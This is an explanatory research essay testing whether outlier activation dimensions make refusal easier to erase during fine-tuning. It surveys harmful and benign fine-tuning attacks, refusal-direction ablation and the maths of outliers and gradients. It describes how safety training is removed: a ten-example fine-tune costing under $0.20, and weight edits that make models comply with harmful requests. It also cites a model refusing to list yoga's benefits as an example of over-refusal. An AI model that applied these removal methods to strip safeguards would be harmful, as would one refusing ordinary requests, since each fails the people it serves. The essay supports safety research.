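# Do outlier activation dimensions make some safety behaviours easier to erase?

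## The hypothesis and the background it needs

Companies train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for working malware. These models often refuse less after fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own data, sometimes even when the data contains nothing harmful. One proposed explanation involves the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Activations vary far more along a few directions than along the rest. The hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes a model mostly along those few directions, so that refusal, or any other safety behaviour stored there, disappears first.

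Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. The share of harmful test requests that the model answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across many subjects, fell less, from 68.6% to 55.0%.

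*Skin-Deep* (2026) tries to predict the loss of safety behaviour with a fragility score computed from the unmodified model alone. But the score covers refusal as a whole, so it doesn't predict which safety behaviours would be lost. A model might, for example, still refuse to write malware but start helping with fraud.

The collapse also depends on how the model is trained. When Guo and colleagues repeated the run with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change, the model gave unsafe answers only 2.4% of the time. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also used LoRA to train the same model on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. An AI judge scored its replies to harmful prompts on a scale from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit help. The average was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after. They then reworded the harmless instructions so that the model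 at first tended to refuse them, but kept the harmless answers. Training on the wording most likely to be refused raised the average score to 2.03. LoRA's protection was also limited in Guo and colleagues' experiments, where unsafe answers rose to 44.8% with 5,000 Alpaca examples.

### The 2023 demonstrations

Researchers have known of the effect since 2023, when *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reported it in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the models using both harmful requests with compliant answers and ordinary instruction data. GPT-4 then graded replies to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5. The starting values differ because the runs used different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

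| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and on Llama 2 it took five updates of the weights.

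Benign training weakened refusal more for some categories of harm than for others. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were the most vulnerable of the eleven categories, in both models and with every benign dataset. Qi and colleagues suggested that the original safety training might have covered some categories less than others, or that the pretraining text was unbalanced. Neither explanation involves outliers. To be useful, the outlier hypothesis should predict which categories are vulnerable better than the number of safety examples in each category does.

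### Coordinates, directions and variance

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. In large models it can have tens of thousands of entries. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, does some computation, and writes to the stream by adding the result. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, and MLP layers work on each token separately. Because layers only add to the stream, what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

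A coordinate is one numbered entry of this vector. A direction is any unit vector in the same space, usually a mix of many coordinates, and its dot product with an activation gives how much of the activation lies along it. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) takes up Tim Dettmers's observation that certain coordinates in large models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is surprising because in theory no coordinate should be special. One could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so one would expect a large feature to spread thinly over many coordinates. Researchers have since used the word "outlier" for several different things, including large values, large variances and spikes on a single token.

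Variance measures how far activations spread around their average, so a coordinate that equals 50 for every token has zero variance even though its value is very large.

A direction can carry most of the variance in a model's activations even when no single coordinate stands out. Suppose a model has two coordinates, and its activations, plotted with one dot per token, form a long thin cloud tilted at 45 degrees. The variance is 9 along the cloud's length and 1 across it, so the long axis, which is the first principal direction, carries 90% of the variance. But each coordinate has a variance of 5, so checking them one at a time would reveal nothing unusual. If the cloud instead lies flat along the horizontal axis, the first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, and the principal direction is an outlier coordinate. In a full-sized model, the principal directions are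 the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how every pair of coordinates varies together.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and quantization

The weights of a model are the entries of its matrices. Fine-tuning computes how a small change to each weight would affect the error on the training examples (the gradient), then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The update is the difference between the weights after training and the weights before. Its energy is the sum of its squared entries, and we can measure what share of that energy lies along a given direction.

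LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, write the result as W′ = W + (α/r)BA, where r is the rank and α is a scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the update has at most 32 independent directions. Full fine-tuning updates spread over many more directions: Biderman and colleagues (2024), cited in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), found that capturing 90% of a full update's energy takes a rank 10 to 100 times larger than that of typical LoRA runs. A finding about where LoRA updates point may therefore not hold for full fine-tuning.

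Directions in weight space are easy to confuse with directions in the residual stream. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made a "danger" direction by fine-tuning a copy of a model on harmful data and subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, its weights moved steadily along that direction while its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. Such a direction spans many weight matrices, and it may or may not be related to high-variance activations.

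Quantization also alters a finished model, but without new training data. It rounds each weight, and sometimes each activation, to the nearest of a small set of levels so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Outliers make this rounding less accurate. Four bits allow 16 levels. If most values lie between −1 and 1 but one reaches 20, evenly spaced levels from −20 to 20 are about 2.7 apart, and every value between −1 and 1 rounds to one of the two levels nearest zero. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) notes that just a few dimensions with extreme values can make compression difficult. Much of what researchers know about outliers comes from attempts to quantize models, and quantization provides a second way to test whether disturbing outliers affects refusal.

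### Measuring refusal

The refusal rate is the share of prompts a model declines to answer. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts for which the safeguard fails, but researchers define failure differently. Guo and colleagues use a judge model, a second language model that grades the reply, to decide whether the answer is unsafe. Wang, Hu and colleagues count any reply that lacks a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", and report the judge's harmfulness score separately. The phrase rule counts gibberish from a broken model as a successful attack, along with refusals in unusual words. A model with a 60% attack success rate in one study can therefore be much less dangerous than a model with the same rate in another.

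### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's residual stream activations over harmful instructions and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this one direction from the activations made the models answer requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. A permanent edit to the weights has the same effect as removing the direction from the activations. With that edit, Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark. Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% under its default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

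Later work found more than one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched with gradients instead of averages and found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, as well as whole cones of directions that all control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to requests that lack necessary information. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Pushing activations along any of them still raised refusal broadly and in much the same way. Removing a direction had a more selective effect, since models without the safety direction still refused roughly 30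 to 50% of prompts that were incomplete or asked for something they could not do.

Detecting harm is also different from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for each. They also found that a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards, can make the model answer a request that it still represents as harmful. Where "safety" sits in a model may therefore depend on which of these directions we choose to look for.

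### The argument in four premises

With this vocabulary one can state the hypothesis as an argument.

1. A few outlier directions carry most of the variance of a model's activations. To matter for refusal, they must do so at the layers and tokens where the model settles whether to refuse. Arditi and colleagues looked for this at the formatting tokens that follow the user's request. A single enormous value on the first token of the prompt would not be enough.

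2. Fine-tuning changes the weights mostly along those directions. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, give a reason to expect something like this. For a matrix that reads from the residual stream, the gradient is a sum of terms δₜaₜᵀ, one per token, where aₜ is the activation that enters the matrix and δₜ is how the error responds to what comes out. Each term contains an activation, so directions with large activations start with an advantage. The premise needs that advantage to survive. Terms from different tokens can cancel, the optimizer rescales what is left, and for matrices that write to the stream the argument does not apply in this form. "Mostly" also asks for a lot. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, any 50 directions hold about 1.2% of the energy of a randomly oriented update, and an update with twice that share still has 97.6% of its energy elsewhere.

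3. Safety features lie in those directions. The refusal direction would have to overlap with the leading principal directions more than a random direction does, and more than the features behind ordinary skills do. To rank safety behaviours against each other, one also needs the overlap to differ between them. The choice of prompts can mislead here. If half of them are harmful and half harmless, the gap between the two averages itself adds variance along the refusal direction, equal to a quarter of the gap's squared length.

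4. Change along those directions erases the behaviour. An update that falls there must harm refusal more than an equally large update elsewhere, and this does not follow from high variance alone, since a strong signal can survive a disturbance that would drown a weak one. The information behind refusal must also really be gone. If it is still present and merely no longer decides the output, the behaviour has been overridden, which is a different failure and probably an easier one to repair.

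The conclusion is that later fine-tuning removes first whichever safety behaviours lie most in outlier directions.

All four premises have to be true of the same model, and of the same directions in it. Outlier coordinates that dominate the variance at one layer don't support the argument if refusal depends on other directions at another layer. No known study tests all four premises on one set of models. The evidence comes from separate literatures on outliers, quantization and harmful fine-tuning, each with its own models and definition of an outlier.

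The hypothesis has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the location of the outlier dimensions predicts which behaviours a model will lose. To test this, a researcher could measure how much each category of refusal overlaps with those dimensions in the original model, rank the categories, fine-tune the model, and check the order in which they fail. The training data would have to be the same throughout, because changing the data alone can greatly change the result. Wang, Hu and colleagues inserted the same four alarming keywords into harmless training prompts, either scattered through the text or appended as a block. After training, harmful prompts got past refusal 69% of the time when the keywords had been scattered and 5% when they had been appended.

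In the weak form of the hypothesis, outlier location is one of several contributors, alongside the training data, the learning rate and the thoroughness of the original safety training. It might explain some of the damage without predicting any ranking of behaviours. A fair test would be to block updates in the high-variance directions and check whether refusal survives better than it does when the same number of random directions are blocked.

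## What counts as an outlier dimension

A researcher testing the hypothesis first has to decide which dimensions are outliers, but the common definitions disagree. In Llama 2, two of the best-known definitions select entirely different dimensions. Refusal could therefore lie in a model's outlier dimensions under one definition but not another.

### The main definitions

Dettmers and colleagues gave an influential definition in 2022, in their work on running large models in 8-bit arithmetic. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) restates it: an outlier feature is a coordinate whose magnitude exceeds 6.0 in more than 25% of layers and on more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 test sequences. A looser version counts any coordinate with a value above 6. Elhage and colleagues applied the looser version to a model with 200 million parameters and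 found 20 to 60 such coordinates, out of 1,280, in a typical layer.

A massive activation is a single value at one coordinate on one token. Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In their example from Llama-2-7B, the largest value is 2,622 and the median is 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values qualify. They always fall in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-13B, they fall in coordinates 2100 and 4743, and only on the first token.

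Sun, Chen and colleagues then applied both definitions to both models. They found 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which shared a coordinate with the massive activations. Coordinate 1415, for example, is enormous on one or two tokens and unremarkable on the rest, so it fails the 6% rule. The outlier features are moderately large on many tokens but never come close to 1,000 times the median.

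Fixed thresholds can also miss outliers in smaller models, which show the same pattern at lower values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) therefore drops the thresholds and takes the largest coordinate on whichever token carries the large values.

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* uses a relative threshold instead of a fixed one, mainly for the last layer. A coordinate is an outlier if its median activation over 50,000 passages falls in the top 1% of all the layer's activations, ranked by absolute value. The last layer had between 4 such coordinates (OPT-13b) and 38 (Qwen-14b), and most of them were not outliers in earlier layers.

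These last-layer outliers make the model more likely to predict common words. When the researchers set all 36 to zero in Pythia-12b, its next-token accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and the number of different tokens it predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only those 36 and zeroed everything else, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Zeroing 36 random coordinates made almost no difference. In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, though, removing the outliers also had little effect.

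None of these definitions uses variance, which is what the hypothesis is about. A high-variance dimension is a coordinate whose values vary much more across tokens than those of other coordinates. The choice of tokens strongly affects which coordinates qualify and where the principal directions point.

An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, use "outlier" for weights and attention scores as well as activations, with a cutoff of 1,000 times the average. Other papers use the word in senses unrelated to outlier dimensions, either for a training example that differs from the rest of its dataset or for an unusual response from a model.

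### A coordinate that is huge on one token

Consider a coordinate that reaches 1,000 on the first token of every prompt, in most layers, and takes ordinary values on every other token.

| Definition | Does this coordinate count? |
|---|---|
| Outlier feature (Dettmers) | No, unless the prompt has 16 tokens or fewer |
| Massive activation | Yes, on the first token |
| Median in the layer's top 1% | No |
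| High-variance dimension | Yes, if the sample includes first tokens |
| Leading principal direction | Yes, if the sample includes first tokens |

The exception for short prompts arises because one token in 16 is 6.25% of the prompt, just over Dettmers's 6%.

One token can strongly affect the variance. Suppose a model has 4,096 coordinates and a prompt has 100 tokens. Coordinate A is 1,000 on the first token and varies around zero with a variance of 1 on the other 99. Coordinate B is 1,000 on every token. The remaining 4,094 coordinates each have a variance of 1.

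The average of A is about 10, so the first token lies 990 above the average and the other 99 lie about 10 below it. The variance of A is roughly (990² + 99 × 10²)/100 = 9,900. The variances of the 4,094 ordinary coordinates add up to 4,094, so A accounts for 71% of the total variance, and the first principal direction points almost exactly along A. Without the first token, A's share drops to 0.02%. In a 4,096-token prompt that includes the first token, it would be about 6%.

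Coordinate B is just as large but has no variance. However, some analyses measure the mean squared activation without first subtracting the average. On that measure, B accounts for 99% of the total and A for 1%. The difference matters here because the gradient contains the activation itself, not its distance from the average.

Real massive activations resemble A within a prompt and B across prompts. In Llama-2-7B, the largest one averaged 2,557 over 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of only 141. This is a problem for the hypothesis because a token in these models receives information only from the tokens before it, so the first token's activations cannot depend on the request that follows. If all of a coordinate's variance comes from the first token, that variance is unrelated to whether the request is harmful.

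### Principal components in real models

The same distortion appears in real measurements. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance lies along the first principal direction at each layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The share is 5% at the input, 59% after layer 2 and 91–93% from layer 3 to layer 7. It is still 64% after the last layer but drops to 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies it stays at about 4–5% throughout, so the dominant direction develops during training.

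Every layer in such a model normalises the stream before reading it. This divides each token's vector by its overall size, so a token with an enormous vector no longer counts for more than the others. The weight matrices that read from the stream therefore probably receive activations much less dominated by one direction than the 90% figures suggest.

Delisle and Tan also recomputed the share without the first token of each passage, using the middle layer of several models:

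| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the dominant direction comes almost entirely from one token. In Pythia and Qwen it survives without that token, but it may still depend on only a few others, because some models also have massive activations on punctuation and on words such as "and" or "of". In Qwen3-8B, a later model, leaving out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest vectors, about one per 128-token passage, cut the share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. Llama can also behave like Pythia. When Delisle and Tan left out the special start token that normally precedes the text, the share stayed at 91% even without the first position.

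The share also depends on the length of the passages, as in the worked example. For layer 6 of Pythia-160M, it was 88% with passages of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. Two researchers who used different passage lengths could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether one direction dominates that layer.

A dominant direction can also hide large errors in the rest of the activations. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each of a model's activations from a few learned directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders captured 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, the relative error on the rest is about 1/(1 − w) times the overall error. For Qwen, that factor is around 890. A method could therefore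 keep 99% of the variance and still discard refusal completely.

The hypothesis concerns the principal directions computed on the tokens where refusal is determined, with any massive-activation tokens excluded or reported separately. A figure such as 97% for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't support the first premise, because no direction comes close to dominating on that model's ordinary tokens.

### Heavy and mild models

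Models differ widely in how extreme their outliers are. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded activations at ordinary words in sentences. The largest values in the middle layers were around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed around 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, a few principal directions accounted for 90% or even 95% of the variance in the middle layers. The variance was not concentrated this way in Llama, Gemma or OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

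How mild Llama's outliers appear depends on which tokens are measured. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in Llama-3-8B too. The results without the first token suggest that Li and Subramani saw so little of them because measurements at ordinary words mostly miss the start token.

Whether OLMo-2's outliers count as mild also depends on the definition. They look mild even on the first token. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports how large the first token's vector becomes relative to the others, and this ratio peaks at 2.7 in OLMo-2-1B and 1.5 in OLMo-2-7B, compared with 10 to 42 in five Pythia models. By the median rule, however, OLMo-2-13B has 24 last-layer outliers, while Llama-3-8B has 12.

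This contrast could help test whether massive activations make refusal fragile. If they do, OLMo-2 should lose refusal less easily than Qwen2.5 after the same fine-tuning. The comparison would be rough because the two families also had different safety training.

### Where outliers come from

**Attention sinks.** In an attention layer, each head (one of several units working in parallel) spreads its attention over the current token and those before it. A function called the softmax makes the attention weights add up to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant. In that case, trained models usually put the attention on the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In Llama-2-7B, massive activations appear in layer 2, and from layer 3 on most of the attention goes to the tokens that have them. An and colleagues add that these tokens contribute unusually small vectors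 when a head attends to them. A head can therefore write less into the stream by attending to the sink.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the link between massive activations and attention by training GPT-2 models in which every attention head could also attend to a learned target separate from the text. These models did not develop massive activations, and they predicted text as well as standard GPT-2 models.

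Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the large values arise. In Llama-2-7B, the second layer's MLP responds strongly to one input direction s. For a token with normalised activation h, it writes approximately λ(s·h)² into certain coordinates, where λ is very large. These coordinates share nearly the same s, so they all become huge together, and only on the few tokens whose activations align with s. The residual stream carries the values forward until one or a few late layers cancel them by writing nearly the same values with the opposite sign. This helps explain why the outliers in the last layer are mostly different from those in earlier layers.

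When the next layer normalises a token with two enormous coordinates, the other coordinates shrink to almost nothing. The result is nearly the same vector in every prompt, which gives the attention heads a fixed target. Most current models are "pre-norm", meaning that each layer normalises its own copy of the residual stream, so the stream itself can grow. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the co-occurrence of massive activations and attention sinks to this design. They could suppress the massive activations and keep the sinks by changing the normalisation. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* gives related evidence from a simplified experiment, in which removing post-normalisation (which rescales a layer's output before it joins the stream) produced a spike on the first token.

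**The optimiser.** Neither attention nor normalisation explains why the large values sit in single coordinates, since a rotated model would work just as well. Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause using kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a token's vector should have a kurtosis of about 3, but in their model it was far higher. The outliers remained when they replaced the normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike. Rotating a finished model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against a role for rounding errors. They then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3.

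That left Adam, the standard optimiser, as the most likely cause. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike those of plain gradient descent. Elhage and colleagues considered the question open. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested this directly in a post on the forum LessWrong. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which has no per-weight scaling. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam but stayed around zero with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

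This is strong evidence about very small models, and there is some evidence from larger ones. McClendon and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2025), who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser and did not get the usual outliers. The theory in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) is also consistent with this. It shows, for a simpler setting in which a model is the product of two matrices, that Adam depends on the choice of coordinates while gradient descent and the newer optimiser Muon do not. Adam also seems to benefit from this dependence, because Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that it trains transformers less well after a random rotation of their weights.

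But kurtosis only detects outliers that line up with coordinates. Rotating a model with a single dominant direction would lower its kurtosis to about 3 without changing how much variance that direction carries. The Adam experiments thus explain why outliers occupy particular coordinates, but they don't show that a model trained another way would lack the high-variance directions that the hypothesis requires.

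Chance largely determines which coordinates become outliers. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and the three largest coordinates on the sink token did not overlap. In the version they tracked over time, the final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. From then on, training keeps these coordinates large despite weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights in most training runs. The raw gradients are far too small to offset this decay, but Adam's scaling amplifies them enough. The coordinates are therefore in place long before a model receives any safety training. An outlier found in one model also can't be used to predict whether the same coordinate is an outlier in another, unless one model descends from the other. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have massive activations in coordinate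 2070, which Sun, Chen and colleagues take as a hint that Mixtral started from Mistral's weights.

### Artefact or function

Researchers disagree about whether transformers need massive activations or merely acquire them from their architecture and training, but a trained model does depend on them. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations of Llama-2-7B to zero in the layer where they first appear, and the model's average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Fixing the massive activations at their average left accuracy at 68.9%, so the model depends on these values being large but hardly at all on how they vary.

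It is less clear whether a new model could do without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report in 2026 that they could suppress massive activations or attention sinks separately without making the model worse at predicting text, which suggests that these may be artefacts.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that outliers serve a function. One competing theory is that they are an artefact of the model using the same stream as working space and to store its answer. Vemula separated these roles by giving models of 160 and 290 million parameters a second stream, which layers could add to but not erase, and from which the model read its final answer. An outlier still formed in this protected stream. In the larger model, the biggest coordinate there was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in a standard model, but it was more concentrated on the first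 token. A penalty meant to make the model write to the protected stream more sparingly increased this concentration further.

Vemula's experiment is evidence against that theory more than against the artefact view in general. One of the comparison models used QK-normalisation, which rescales the vectors that attention heads compare. In an ordinary single stream, this lowered the ratio from 28 to 7 and removed the concentration on the first token, and the model predicted text about as well. So at least small models can work without a strong first-token outlier. The two sides also disagree less than they appear to, because a model trained in the usual way may come to rely on an outlier that a different design would never have needed, and the hypothesis concerns models that already exist.

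### After instruction tuning

Sun, Chen and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B with their fine-tuned chat versions and found massive activations in largely the same places and at largely the same sizes. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fine-tuning acts mainly on outliers, because the large values come from a few weights in early layers, and fine-tuning could change how later layers use a coordinate without changing its value.

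Mixtral-8x7B was the exception, because its massive activations on line breaks disappeared after instruction tuning while those on other tokens remained. Line breaks matter because many chat formats put them among the tokens that follow the user's request, which is where Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction. A test of the hypothesis should therefore locate the outliers in the chat model, at those tokens, since the base model may have them elsewhere.

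## Why a gradient step should favour high-variance directions

The second premise is that fine-tuning changes the weights mostly along a model's high-variance directions. The gradient formula gives good reason to expect this, at least early in training and in the matrices that read from the residual stream. The case is weaker for long training runs, for Adam and LoRA, and for matrices that write to the stream.

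### The gradient as a sum of activations

Consider a matrix W that turns an activation a into an output y = Wa. Each output yᵢ is the sum of Wᵢⱼaⱼ over all input coordinates j, so nudging the weight Wᵢⱼ changes yᵢ by the size of the nudge times aⱼ. Let δᵢ be how fast the training error changes with yᵢ. The gradient for the weight Wᵢⱼ is then δᵢaⱼ, and the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product δaᵀ, which has δᵢaⱼ in row i and column j. The contributions of all the tokens in a batch add up:

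G = Σₜ δₜaₜᵀ

Here δₜ is the gradient passed back from the later layers. Every row of G is a weighted sum of activations, so a plain gradient step can't change how the matrix responds to a direction that is absent from all the training activations.

The energy of G along a unit direction u is the squared length of Gu = Σₜ δₜ(aₜ·u). The upstream gradients δₜ determine how this energy depends on the activation variance along u.

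Suppose first that they average zero and are unrelated to the activations and to one another. The products between different tokens then average to zero, and the energy along u is proportional to the average of (a·u)². If the activations also average zero, this is the variance, so a direction with 100 times the variance gets 100 times the energy.

Now suppose the error is consistent across tokens, because W differs from the ideal matrix by a fixed amount E. With a squared-error loss, every token's upstream gradient is δₜ = Eaₜ. Along a principal direction with variance λ, N tokens give Gu = NλEu, so the energy grows with λ². If the weights are equally wrong along both directions, the one with 100 times the variance has 10,000 times the energy.

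*PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026) uses the first part of this argument to save memory during reinforcement learning. It keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along 128 directions, chosen to capture as much of the layer's input as possible. In a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, those directions held 45.5% of the gradient's energy, compared with 7.3% for 128 random ones. The tendency is strong, but more than half of the energy lay outside those directions.

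Ruscio and Thompson's measurements seem closer to the case where upstream gradients are unrelated to the activations. When they continued ordinary next-token training of Pythia-410M, the 50 leading input directions of the attention matrices held almost the same share of the raw gradient's energy as of the activation variance (a ratio of 1.01). On chat data the ratio was 0.71. Pairing each upstream gradient with the activation of a randomly chosen token hardly changed how concentrated the gradient's energy was.

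### A worked example

For example, a layer might have one output and two uncorrelated inputs, a₁ and a₂, with means of zero and variances of 100 and 1. If both weights are 0.1 too high, the output is wrong by 0.1a₁ + 0.1a₂. With a loss of half the squared error, the average gradient for each weight is the weight's error times the variance of its input, which is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second.

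Plain gradient descent multiplies each weight's gradient by a learning rate, here 0.001. In the simplest case, Adam's per-weight scaling leaves only the sign of each gradient, so both weights move by the same amount, here 0.01. The typical change in the output from moving a weight is the size of the step times the standard deviation of that weight's input. The standard deviation is 10 for the first input and 1 for the second.

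| | First input (variance 100) | Second input (variance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 0.1 |
| Plain gradient step | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Output change from the plain step | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Adam-like sign step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Output change from the sign step | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The plain step puts 99.99% of its energy in the first weight. The sign step divides its energy equally, but it still changes the output ten times more through the first input. An update spread evenly over the weights can therefore still change the model's behaviour mainly through high-variance inputs, and a study that measures only how update energy is distributed would miss this.

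The equal steps also depend on the high-variance direction being a single coordinate. Suppose instead that it is diagonal, so the two inputs mostly rise and fall together. The variance is 100 along this diagonal and 1 along the other, and the weight error is again 0.1 along each. The gradients for the two weights are then 7.14 and 7.00. Because they have the same sign, the sign step moves both weights equally, so the whole step is along the high-variance diagonal. Adam therefore spreads the update when the outlier is a single coordinate, but may not when it is a diagonal direction. In real models, Adam reduces the concentration but does not remove it.

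LoRA's weight change is a multiple of BA, and training normally starts with B at zero and A random. The first step can therefore change only B, so the weight change lies along A's random rows instead of along the activations. A picks up activation directions only as it trains. This might be one reason LoRA preserved refusal so much better than full fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' 100-example runs, although LoRA's tighter limit on how the weights can change is a simpler explanation.

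### High-variance directions learn faster, not further

If plain gradient descent continues in the two-input example, each step removes 10% of the remaining error in the first weight and 0.1% in the second. The first error falls below a tenth of its starting value after 22 steps, and the second after 2,302. After 22 steps, more than 99.9% of the update energy is in the first weight, but by the time both errors vanish, each weight has moved by 0.1 and the energy is evenly split.

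Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, proved a general version of this for networks of several layers without nonlinearities. If the layers are wide and the learning rate μ is small, the share of the error that remains along principal direction j after t steps is approximately

(1 − μdⱼL)ᵗ

where dⱼ measures how much the data vary along that direction and L is the number of layers. They call the effect principal-component bias. It concerns speed alone, since every direction approaches the same best solution. In their image experiments, the best solution often had larger weights along low-variance directions, so a long run could end with most of its update energy there. The bias disappeared when they whitened the images, which means rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction.

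The effect was weaker in ordinary nonlinear image classifiers and appeared mostly early in training. Hacohen and Weinshall tested such networks on images reduced to their first one or ten principal components, and accuracy peaked after a few passes through the training data and then declined. When the images kept 100 or 1,000 components, accuracy rose for longer, which suggests that the networks relied on the leading components first and learned to use the others later.

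Fine-tuning is usually short, which favours the early phase. But these networks started from random weights, whereas a chat model has already had a very long training run. By the same logic, that run should have removed most of the error along high-variance directions. If the remaining weight errors in the example were 0.001 and 0.1, both gradients would be 0.1 and the advantage would disappear. How much of the advantage returns depends on how far the new data require the weights to move along each direction, which variance alone doesn't determine.

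### How training on one prompt affects another

*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024), a tutorial on training wide networks, shows that a gradient step aligns the weights with their input. For a single example and learning rate η, the update is −ηδaᵀ. When the same activation comes in again, the output changes by −η‖a‖²δ, which is the general form of the output change in the table. The norm is squared because the update contains the activation and is then multiplied by it again to produce the output.

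The gradient step on activation a also changes the output for a different activation b, by −η(a·b)δ. Training on a harmless prompt therefore affects the output on a harmful one in proportion to the dot product of their activations. Suppose the two activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which share a large first coordinate and differ only in the second. Their dot product is 99, and the dot product of the first with itself is 101, so the step changes the output on the harmful prompt by 98% as much as on the harmless one. Harmless training data could plausibly disturb refusal in this way.

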